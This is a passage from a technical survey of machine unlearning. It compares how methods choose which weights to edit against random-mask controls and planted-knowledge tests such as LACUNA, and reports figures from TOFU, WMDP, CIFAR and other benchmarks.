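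Tian and colleagues tested MemFlex on their own benchmark, which separates what a model should forget about a person or book from what it may keep. For example, a model might have to forget a famous author's home address but could keep the titles of the novels. On two models with 7 billion weights, MemFlex raised average success by 7.97% over earlier methods. Its advantage on private data came from keeping the permitted facts, and it was only modestly successful at forgetting.

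Figures from different papers cannot be combined into one ranking. Plain GradDiff on the same Zephyr model leaves 34% accuracy on WMDP biology in the WAGLE paper and 58% in the ReGLU paper. One reason is that the ReGLU paper excludes any model that lost more than 5% of its general ability, whereas the WAGLE paper's GradDiff model had lost 23% of its MMLU score. GradDiff with WAGLE kept 95.1% of that score and left an average WMDP accuracy of 31.3%, which is lower than ReGLU's 35.1% and so appears better. But the WAGLE figure comes from training the selected weights directly and the ReGLU figure from training adapters, and neither paper tests the other's method. None of these papers compares PerTA with WAGLE, MemFlex or FILA.

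### Deleting a single record

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) compares SSD itself with gradient-based methods, but in a small synthetic network rather than a language model. The network assigns a probability to every pairing of a color and a shape, such as a red circle, and its training data contain each pair once. When a request deletes one pair, that pair's probability should fall to zero and all the others should stay equal, so the correct result is known exactly.

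With 256 pairs, SSD at its usual threshold of 10 left the target's probability unchanged, probably because hardly any weight is used for only one pair. The weights that respond to red, for example, are used for every red shape. Gradient ascent and NPO without retain training pushed the probability below a thousandth of a percent of its original value, but they shifted about 12% of the remaining probability to the wrong pairs. Adding retain training to NPO reduced this distortion to 2.5%, compared with 0.03% for retraining.

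The study also counts a request as covered if a detector reliably notices the deletion and rarely mistakes the deletion of another pair for it. With 16 pairs, NPO with retain training covered 98% of requests and SSD covered none. Training that combines gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on the rest covered 60% of the 16 requests, but it covered none when a mask restricted it to the 10% of weights with the largest forget gradients. That mask ignores the retain set, so it selects weights more crudely than WAGLE or SSD does.

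### Compute, data and settings

Methods that skip training need little computation. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card, with language models of up to about 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues prepared their methods for a model with 8 billion weights in less than 15 minutes on a single older data-center chip. PerTA requires a short fine-tuning run on the forget set and one gradient computation on each of the forget and retain sets. It took much less time than NPO with retain training, and the difference grew with the size of the forget set. Estimating the gradients from a fifth of the examples worked about as well as using all of them.

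Calculating importance scores to steer training adds computing time to the training itself. For the 10% forget set of TOFU, which contains 400 questions, preparing FILA's starting point for a 7-billion-weight model took 23.3 GPU hours. VILA took 0.8 hours, and ReGLU took 0.5, or 0.1 with a faster approximation. MemFlex instead cuts the time per training step by 11.76% because it changes fewer modules.

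The guided methods also add settings to choose. WAGLE's $\gamma$ ranges from one millionth on TOFU to one million on a toxic-language removal task, and Jia and colleagues searched for the mask size separately for each task. ReGLU lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 44.5% to 30.1% with $\beta$ at 0.3, but only to 38.2% at 0.1 and 42.6% at 0.7. PerTA has an advantage here because its formula sets the strength for every weight. Scaling the whole subtraction by one constant could also work reasonably well, but only with the right constant, which Cai and colleagues had to find by trial.

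### The argument from selectivity

Sondej's progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, draws on hundreds of small experiments over eight months and argues that most unlearning fails because it breaks too much. Nearly every method made the forget set unlikely, but light retraining usually restored the knowledge quickly. Sondej's explanation is that a model can stop saying that the capital of France is Paris in many ways, most of which don't involve forgetting that fact. For example, it can forget what "capital" means, or stop putting a noun after "is". When Sondej's team made a model unlearn the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, which suggests that much of the damage was to the English word "capital".

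Sondej's remedy, Disruption Masking, tries to prevent such damage, whereas other unlearning methods train on the retain set to repair it. At every step, it changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign. For example, if lowering a weight makes "Paris" less likely, the method lowers it only if doing so also reduces the loss on the retain examples. If the two gradients were unrelated, about half the weights would change at each step.

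The team combined this mask with meta-learning, in which a copy of the model keeps relearning the unwanted material so that training can keep finding and removing it. The combination outperformed TAR, the best earlier method they tested, by 40%. TAR already uses meta-learning, so the gain likely comes from the mask, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

Some other results fit the diagnosis. Cai and colleagues found that, of the 30 weights that plain task arithmetic would increase the most on a small TOFU request, most would change in the direction that raises the retain loss. In the color and shape study, deleting one pair with NPO and retain training mainly harmed pairs that shared its color or shape. These pairs made up 12% of the alternatives but 77% of the cases in which the detector wrongly reported a deletion.

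None of this shows that the importance scores work. Sondej's report lists two methods similar to those in this section among its failures: deleting neurons that are active on the forget set and inactive on the retain set, and deleting weights by importance. Deleting weights worked much better than deleting neurons, but the unlearning didn't survive retraining in either case. Restricting unlearning to the small percentage of weights that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set helped somewhat, but Disruption Masking later did better. Locating the responsible weights once and then continuing to unlearn there worked about as well as full meta-learning at first, but later the location seemed to be out of date. WAGLE and MemFlex also fix their choice of weights before training begins.

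A critic in the comments questioned whether the comparison was fair, because one plot showed the method badly damaging the model without the mask, and better settings might have avoided that damage. Sondej replied that the plot held the amount of retain training constant, and that a fairer claim might be that the mask achieves the same result with less compute. The critic also found the drop in WMDP accuracy surprisingly small. Sondej agreed, and attributed it to the method still not being selective enough and to training text that overlapped little with the test questions. A newer version with a more targeted forget set lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28%, close to guessing, with almost no increase in the loss on ordinary text. Because the method and the forget set changed together, it is unclear how much selectivity alone contributed to the improvement.

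## Chosen weights compared with random ones

WAGLE's mask preserved general knowledge on WMDP, but this doesn't show that WAGLE chose the right weights, because freezing any part of a model may limit the damage. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests such an effect for SalUn, a method for image models that trains only half of the weights. When SalUn is used without retain data, its mask probably acts as a regularizer, which keeps training from changing weights unrelated to the forget set. Training on retain data seems to restrain these changes enough without the mask.

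A random mask also limits training, so it is a good control. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's general accuracy from 60% to 45% without a mask, but only to 55% with a chosen mask. If a random mask of the same size also gives 55%, the ten-point gain comes from training fewer weights. If it gives 47%, eight of the ten points come from the choice of weights. The random weights should be of the same kind as the chosen ones, and the rest of the training should stay the same. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw may do well by chance.

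### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

Doubts about localization go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, in which Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model can no longer give the right answer. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large return suggests that information about the fact passes through those layers.

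Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They then overwrote each fact at different layers with ROME, which changes a single weight matrix. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best where the traces are strongest. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's edits were over 96% successful at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result was similar with other editing methods and when the goal was to erase a fact, with tracing adding at most about three percentage points to the variation explained.

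Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds up at other layers. If so, tracing might correctly locate the information without helping to choose where to edit.

### Lee and colleagues' two experiments

Lee and colleagues applied the random control to unlearning. They worked on the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think language models keep most of their factual knowledge. Such a layer computes a list of coefficients $m_i$ from its input and uses them to add up the rows of a weight matrix:

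$$\text{output}=\sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Each row $v_i$ is a value vector. In a common interpretation, the coefficient measures how well the input matches a stored item, and the value vector holds that item's content.

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to make a Llama model with 8 billion weights and an OLMo model with 7 billion forget 10% of the TOFU questions. They ranked the value vectors with three localization methods, WAGLE, MemFlex and Activations. Activations multiplies the size of each coefficient by the length of its value vector. They then applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors in each ranking and, for comparison, to a random 10%.

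To get a full trade-off curve for each choice, they blended the original and unlearned weights in steps of 5% and measured extraction strength on both sets at each step. A larger area under the curve means more forgetting for the same loss on the retain set. They also recorded TOFU's forget quality, where zero is ideal, at the point where the model had lost 5% of its general usefulness.

| Vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
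|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

The random vectors did best in every column. Their lead over WAGLE in area on Llama is 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 between random draws, so that difference means little. On OLMo, their leads in area range from 0.040 to 0.074, far more than the random draws differ.

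The comparison was somewhat unfair to WAGLE and MemFlex, because WAGLE normally scores single weights and MemFlex scores whole modules. To score a value vector with WAGLE, Lee and colleagues averaged the signed scores of its weights, so positive and negative scores could cancel. They therefore also ran the original WAGLE on Llama, training the top 80% of individual weights. Its area was 0.532, compared with 0.536 for random weights, and its forget quality was −13.5, compared with −11.4. When they returned to value vectors and either reduced the selection to 5% or replaced NPO with RMU, WAGLE's area was 0.005 larger than with random selection, but its forget quality was still worse.

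These results could mean that the methods fail to find the right weights, or that finding them doesn't help. The second experiment distinguishes between these explanations by storing the knowledge in known weights. Lee and colleagues trained a model on the retained authors alone, picked 10% of its value vectors at random, and taught it the forget set by changing only those vectors. They then unlearned the forget set in either the same vectors or another random 10% drawn from the rest. They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning methods: NPO, RMU, WGA (a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently), and DPO (which trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know"). The table shows the area under the curve.

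| Method | Llama, known location | Llama, elsewhere | OLMo, known location | OLMo, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

When forget quality is included, the known location did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values from five seeds don't prove that the two locations are equally good, but any advantage in area is probably small, because the scores for the two locations differed by 0.018 or less on average.

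Lee and colleagues tested on Llama whether the known location would do better if training gave more guidance about what each layer should compute. They trained the selected vectors to reproduce the outputs of every feed-forward layer in the model that had never seen the forget set. Vectors elsewhere reproduced these outputs about as well as the vectors that had learned the material.

This is possible because a layer's output is a sum, so a change to one term can offset a change to another. In the two-weight model, whose output is $w_1+w_2$, if learning something raised $w_1$ from 2 to 2.3, lowering $w_2$ from −1 to −1.3 would restore the old output but leave $w_1$ at 2.3. Likewise, when Lee and colleagues unlearned the forget set by changing other weights, they froze the vectors that had learned it, so every weight change that encoded it remained. Their scores, which are computed from the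 model's outputs, were as high as when they changed those vectors directly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the trade-off between forgetting and retention, but little evidence of whether the stored knowledge is gone. Later work with planted knowledge, such as LACUNA, tries to test that.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial. Ordinary training changes all the weights, and they don't know whether their result holds for knowledge learned that way. They chose 10% because a model could still learn the forget set about as well as with full training. They also left out the attention layers.

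### SalUn's mask and a random half of the weights

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, use a simple mask. They compute the average gradient of the loss on the forget set and select weight $i$ if

$$|g_{f,i}| \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is usually the median, so the mask covers half of the weights. They then train these weights on random wrong labels for the forget set, along with correct labels for the retain set. The mask ignores the retain set, so a weight that matters to every class can pass as easily as one that matters only to the forget set.

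Fan and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 images by random relabelling. Averaged over accuracy and membership scores, the result was 7.15 points away from the retrained network without the mask and 1.15 points away with it. They also compared their mask with a random one in an image-generating model that had to forget airplanes. The random mask led to some noisy images and lowered the quality of other classes. They show only sample images as evidence for this, so it is hard to judge how large or consistent the effect was.

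Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the random control for image classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They removed one class at a time from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten classes and three random seeds for each data set. They trained either the weights in SalUn's mask, an equal number of random weights, or all the weights, and kept everything else the same. They also tried a mask that selected the half of the weights with the highest empirical Fisher scores on the forget set.

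All of these stopped the network from predicting the forgotten class. To see what information about the class remained in the network, Habbati and colleagues averaged the network's activations for five images from that class. They then checked whether the activations for other images of the class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. The table gives the percentage that were.

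| Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 ± 0.3 | 25.5 ± 5.4 |
| Random mask | 93.9 ± 0.5 | 26.7 ± 4.8 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 ± 0.2 | 25.6 ± 2.4 |
| All weights | 93.6 ± 0.8 | 27.4 ± 4.2 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 25.5 ± 0.2 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 ± 1.2 | 22.4 ± 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask and the random mask differed by 0.6 points before rounding. Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than 5 points (p < 0.001). This result is stronger evidence of similarity than a high p-value in an ordinary test.

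However, the original network scored 94.3% on the same measure, so none of the masks removed much. Random relabelling failed to change how the network represents a class internally, and choosing weights with SalUn didn't fix that. The choice of weights might matter more with a method that removed more. The study doesn't dispute SalUn's published results on accuracy and membership.

CIFAR-100 left more room for a difference, because the original network scored 67.9% and all the masks brought this down to about the retrained network's level. But results varied so much between classes that the test could show neither a difference nor equivalence between SalUn's mask and the random one. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes. A simple classifier trained on the activations gave steadier results. SalUn's mask, the random mask and no mask differed by at most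 0.6 points, compared with a gap of about 5 points between SalUn and the retrained network.

### Gradient concentration as an explanation

Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to where the gradient is largest. Before masking, the last two of ResNet-18's four main stages and the output layer together account for about 92% of the squared forget-set gradient on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. Any mask that includes many of these weights will therefore change much the same part of the network.

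Layer size largely explains this concentration, because the same layers contain about 94% of the weights in a ResNet-18 of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the last stage and the output layer alone account for about 83% of the squared gradient and 75% of the weights. The squared gradient is therefore spread over the stages roughly in proportion to their size. A random mask also samples each stage in proportion to its size, so it selects weights mostly in the same layers.

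Their follow-up experiment contradicts part of the explanation. They froze the last stage and the output layer and trained only the other 25% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, so the network can stop predicting a class without any change to its late weights. On CIFAR-100, however, 59% of the forgotten images remained close to their class average, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. Changing the late layers moved more of the forgotten images away from their class average, but simple classifiers could separate the class about equally well in both cases.

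A better explanation for the tie is that SalUn's mask is barely specific to the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each cover half of the network would be expected to overlap by about 0.333. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's masks for different classes overlapped by 0.397, and a mask computed from the retain set overlapped with the forget-set mask by almost as much, 0.395. Many of the selected weights apparently have large gradients on any images.

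The Fisher mask shared most of its weights with SalUn's, with overlaps of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so it adds little independent evidence. Unlike SSD, the Fisher mask also ignores the retain set. Habbati and colleagues tried subtracting the retain gradient from the forget gradient, which hardly made the mask more specific, but they tested this on only one class with one seed.

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) make fuller use of the retain set. They extend DEL, a method from *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* that fine-tunes only the weights it identifies as critical for the forget set. They compute SNIP's weight-times-gradient score on each set, then subtract or divide the two scores to favour neurons whose weights score high on the forget set and low on the retain set.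 They reset the weights in the selected neurons, 30% of the total, to random values and retrain them on the retain set.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues look for damage that average accuracy might hide. For each forgotten image, they pick the most similar retained image of the same class, which gives 4,575 images. They report that taking the retain set into account when selecting weights consistently reduced the damage to these images across eleven settings. This is evidence against selecting weights by forget-set importance alone. It doesn't show that the new rule beats random selection, because selecting by forget-set importance may do worse than random, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

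### Edits to the components that look up facts

The best evidence for choosing weights carefully comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning*, in which Guo and colleagues select entire feed-forward layers. To find where a model looks up an athlete's sport, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the classifiers became much more accurate between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8. They took the feed-forward layers in this range as the site of the lookup and trained only those. They compared this with training components that contained the same number of weights but were chosen by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, or at random.

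One task was to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. In training, the model had to complete sentences. One test used the same format, and the other used multiple-choice questions with four sports as options. On both tests, a lower percentage means fewer correct answers about these athletes.

| Components trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
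| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All components | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After an edit to the weights chosen by attribution patching, the model could no longer complete the sentences but still answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the edit looked successful in only one format. The effect of training the fact-lookup layers carried over to multiple choice, as the paper's hypothesis about lookup and extraction predicts.

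The random result is hard to interpret because a poorly suited learning rate may explain why the model barely forgot anything, even in the format used for training. Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended heavily on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for fact lookup, causal tracing and full training. For the random selection, they used the rate chosen for causal tracing. Fact lookup's lead over full training is also hard to interpret, because both scores are below the 25% that a model would get by guessing.

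Their editing experiments provide stronger evidence. When they replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, only the edits to fact-lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. These edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits to the other selections. On CounterFact, a set of more varied facts, editing the fact-lookup layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions, including when compared with editing random components and random feed-forward layers.

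Fact-lookup edits outperformed the random controls less clearly on other tests. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Edits to random components and random feed-forward layers were competitive with fact-lookup edits on this test. In two of the three models, classifiers trained on the activations found the least trace of the old answers after fact-lookup edits, but in the third, random feed-forward layers and full training were competitive. The evidence that fact-lookup edits carry over to a new question format is therefore stronger than the evidence that they remove the underlying knowledge.

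### Masks that follow the gradients

*Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (Dine, Furon and Faure, 2025) uses a different kind of mask, which changes during training. It updates a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign, as in Sondej's Disruption Masking. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so two variants use the probability that the true signs agree. If the unlearning gradient is positive with probability 0.9 and the retain gradient with probability 0.8, the signs agree with probability $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. One variant updates only weights whose probability of agreement exceeds a chosen threshold, and the other multiplies each weight's update by that probability.

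The results below are for removing a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 images by relabelling. The network was a VGG-16, another type of image classifier. Agreement is the share of forgotten images on which the edited and retrained networks make the same prediction.

| Mask | Forget accuracy minus retrained | Agreement with retrained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 points | 93.2% | 92.8% |
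| SalUn | 4.7 points | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Same sign | 2.3 points | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Probability threshold | 0.5 points | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Probability factor | 0.4 points | 90.6% | 91.7% |

SalUn's mask did about the same as no mask, unlike in Fan and colleagues' tests, which used a different network and different settings. The masks based on agreement brought forget accuracy much closer to the retrained network's. But the resulting networks matched its individual predictions less often, so they got closer to the right number of errors partly by misclassifying the wrong images. On a data set of house numbers, the simple same-sign rule combined with gradient ascent reduced test accuracy from 94.8% to 76.0%. Dine and colleagues attribute this drop to noisy gradients, and the variants that allow for noise avoided it.

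Dine and colleagues did not test a random mask. Still, changing fewer weights probably doesn't fully explain their results, because that alone would normally slow the forgetting, and their masks sped it up. The masks may help by removing the updates in which training on the retain set works against the forgetting. If so, the benefit depends on comparing the two gradients at every step and doesn't support the idea that a fixed set of weights stores the forget set.

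### Mask size, placement and deletion

The size of the masks may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. A random mask that covers a share $r$ of the weights will contain, on average, a share $r$ of the weights in a chosen mask of the same size. SalUn's usual mask would therefore share about half of its weights with a random one, and WAGLE's 80% mask about four-fifths, which limits how different the results can be. The 1.7% of weights that SSD changed to remove rockets would share almost none. But size cannot explain the result of Lee and colleagues' planted-knowledge experiment, where the two selections had no vectors in common. Habbati and colleagues also tried masks of 10%, 30% and 70% on three classes and found no consistent advantage for SalUn.

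The unit of selection may matter more. A mask of individual weights or value vectors usually includes some from most layers, whether they were chosen by score or at random, so training can change nearly every stage of the computation. The fact-lookup selection was much coarser: for 16 CounterFact facts in one model, it contained 1.1 billion weights, all in a few feed-forward layers, and excluded the components that later extract the answer. Habbati and colleagues also saw a large effect on CIFAR-100 only when they froze the late layers completely. Choosing the right layers may therefore help even if choosing particular weights within them doesn't. Testing this would require comparing layer selection with weight selection in the same model, with the same training and random controls for both.

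The ties with random selection also all come from methods that retrain the selected weights. Training can suppress an answer by adjusting almost any large enough group of weights, even one that had nothing to do with the answer before. Deletion only removes weights, so its effect depends on what they were already doing. In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the damage from deletion varied greatly with the choice of weights. The ties are therefore evidence against WAGLE, MemFlex and SalUn as ways to choose weights for retraining, but they don't show whether SSD, which shrinks weights without retraining them, would do as well with random ones.

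Guo and colleagues did test deletion, by training a mask that set some weights in the selected components to zero. When they compared deletions of equal size, the effects of those in the fact-lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions. But an optimizer chose the individual weights within each selection, so this is again evidence about the choice of layers. Studies that remove weights to explain a behaviour test more directly whether choosing weights by importance score works better than choosing them at random.

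## Tests in which the storage location is known

A random control shows whether a choice of weights improves an edit, but not whether the chosen weights hold the knowledge. Nobody knows where an ordinary trained model stores its knowledge, so a localization method's result can't be checked against the true location. Comparing it with a second method's result doesn't solve this, because that result can't be checked either. Boglioni and colleagues object to this circularity.

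Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, argue for examining an unlearned model's weights as well as its behaviour. They infer where a concept is stored from the words that weight vectors promote. This is a different kind of evidence from a gradient, but the location is still an estimate.

Researchers can avoid the circle by training new material into weights that they chose beforehand, as Lee and colleagues did.

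### Planting and deleting memorized text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained language models to store single sentences in known weights. The sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and the models had been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a new copy of the model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in the feed-forward layers, and trained only these until the model had memorized the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so a localization method does well if it ranks the neurons with the changed vectors highest.

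They tested five methods. Zero-out deletes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the sentence rises. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients for a neuron's activation as the activations increase from zero to their normal values. Activations is the score that Lee and colleagues later used. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from pruning. They give every neuron a multiplier and train all the multipliers together, keeping the loss on the sentence low while a penalty pushes as many multipliers as possible toward zero. They then select the neurons whose multipliers stay high. Hard Concrete also pushes the multipliers toward either 0 or 1, since each neuron will eventually be either kept or deleted.

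The planting test uses artificial memories, so Chang and colleagues added a deletion test on text that the models had memorized during their original training. For each of two Pythia models, they collected 505 passages for which the model, given the first 32 tokens, could produce the next 48 almost word for word. They deleted the neurons that a method selected for one passage and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in the others.

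The table shows both tests for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. In the planting columns, each method selects as many neurons as the researchers planted. In the deletion columns, each method selects 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Found, 1% planted | Found, 0.1% planted | Accuracy lost, target passage | Accuracy lost, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
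| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-out | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Activations | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

All five methods found far more planted neurons than chance would, but even the best found fewer than half of them. Selecting more neurons finds more of the planted ones but also brings in more of the others. In the larger Pythia model, with 0.1% of the neurons planted, Hard Concrete found 82% of them when it selected 0.5% of all neurons, but only about one in six of those it selected was planted. A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the trained vectors may have contributed nothing to the memory. Chang and colleagues suspect that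 this happens less often when they plant the memory in fewer neurons, which would help explain why the scores are higher at 0.1%.

The weak result for Zero-out matters for importance scores in general, because Zero-out directly measures what Optimal Brain Damage estimates with derivatives, the increase in loss from a single deletion. It still found only 11% of the planted neurons when 1% of neurons were planted, so better derivatives would not have helped. Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods did better because they evaluate many neurons at once. Activations also scored low, so it was already known to be poor at finding planted neurons when it and two other methods lost in Lee and colleagues' comparison with random vectors.

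The deletion test includes a row for randomly chosen neurons, a control that the published tests of SSD lack. Deleting a random 0.5% of neurons lowered the score on the target passage by 0.3 points, while deleting selected neurons lowered it by 25 to 53 points. So which neurons are chosen matters a lot when an edit only deletes them.

The methods that erased the target best also did the most damage to other passages, partly because they erased more. When Hard Concrete deleted 0.1% of neurons instead of 0.5%, the target lost 29.0 points and other passages lost 3.7, so integrated gradients was more selective at a similar level of forgetting. In the larger Pythia model, Hard Concrete was slightly more selective on the same comparison.

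In GPT-2 XL, the damage fell mostly on related text. Deleting the neurons for one mailing address also hurt other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several of these literary sources together, which may be how the model learned to associate them. Either Hard Concrete can't isolate the neurons for one passage, or the model uses the same neurons for several related passages. The deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, no method could delete one passage by removing whole neurons without damaging related ones.

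The memories also seem to be spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased a passage much better than deleting the same total number in a single layer. The exception was the lowest layer, where deletion hurt every passage.

### LACUNA's invented people

Chang and colleagues tested localization methods but not unlearning methods. LACUNA, the testbed from Boglioni and colleagues, tests unlearning and uses far more planted material. Its data describe 1,200 invented people in articles, social media posts, forum discussions, reviews, and question-answer pairs. Boglioni and colleagues mixed these texts with ordinary text and continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on the mixture.

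Each of six groups of people had a mask covering a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight in more than one mask. The eligible weights exclude the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Training on text about a person could change only the weights in the mask for that person's group. Training on ordinary text could change every weight, which kept the models' general abilities close to their original level. A short round of further training on the last two layers then taught the models to answer questions about people.

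Three groups belong to the forget set and three to the retain set, so the forget mask and the retain mask each cover 15% of the eligible weights and do not overlap. The personal details are email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. For each of these four kinds, the released test has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, chosen from those whose details the model had memorized.

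The task is easier than it sounds because the forget and retain questions always ask for different kinds of detail. This design was chosen because some methods forgot poorly in preliminary experiments when both sets asked for the same kind. A model made to forget some people's email addresses might stop giving email addresses altogether, and the retain questions would not reveal it.

### Localization precision

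Boglioni and colleagues give each weight a score based on how it changed, to see where an unlearning method acted. Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 0.03 and 0.01, and two outside changed by 0.02 and 0. The weight inside the mask changed more in three of the four pairs that take one weight from each group, so the precision is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that weights inside the mask were no more likely to have the higher score than weights outside it.

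Boglioni and colleagues tried several scores, including the size of the change, how far it reversed the change made by planting, and a combination of all their measures. They reported the best result for each method.

The tests covered three unlearning methods and OracleGrad. SimNPO trains without localization. MemFlex trains only selected modules. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits a few feed-forward layers in a way meant to leave other facts unchanged. OracleGrad is a version of GradDiff that is given the storage location and may change only the weights in the forget mask.

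The table gives the results for email addresses. Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, so lower is better on the forget set.

| Method | Exact memorization, 1B | Precision, 1B | Exact memorization, 7B | Precision, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
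| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

No real method did meaningfully better than chance, and the other three kinds of detail gave almost the same precision. The oracle's 0.915 is high by construction, since OracleGrad could change only weights inside the mask. It may fall short of 1 because some weights inside the mask never changed and so tied with those outside.

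Even SimNPO's small margin may have little to do with the forget set. When Boglioni and colleagues counted the forget and retain masks together as the target, SimNPO's precision on email addresses in the smaller model rose from 0.515 to 0.519. If SimNPO had favoured only the forget weights, adding the retain weights to the target should have lowered its precision. It seems to change weights that hold any personal data very slightly more often than other weights.

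Forgetting was only loosely related to precision. On phone numbers in the smaller model, the oracle left exact memorization at 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for SimNPO and 1.5% for MemFlex. The oracle's advantage was clearer in what it preserved. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. MemFlex also kept MMLU nearly intact and still ranked the right tokens first for the retained details in the larger model. But after MemFlex was used to forget email addresses, the model gave the retained answers a probability close to zero, compared with 99.9% for the oracle.

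### Why gradients miss the planted weights

Boglioni and colleagues do not find SimNPO's low precision surprising, because many different changes to the weights can satisfy the same unlearning objective. The mathematics of a feed-forward layer suggests a more specific reason. The layer's output is the sum of its value vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by its coefficient $m_i$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, then

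$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=m_i\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}=g\cdot v_i.$$

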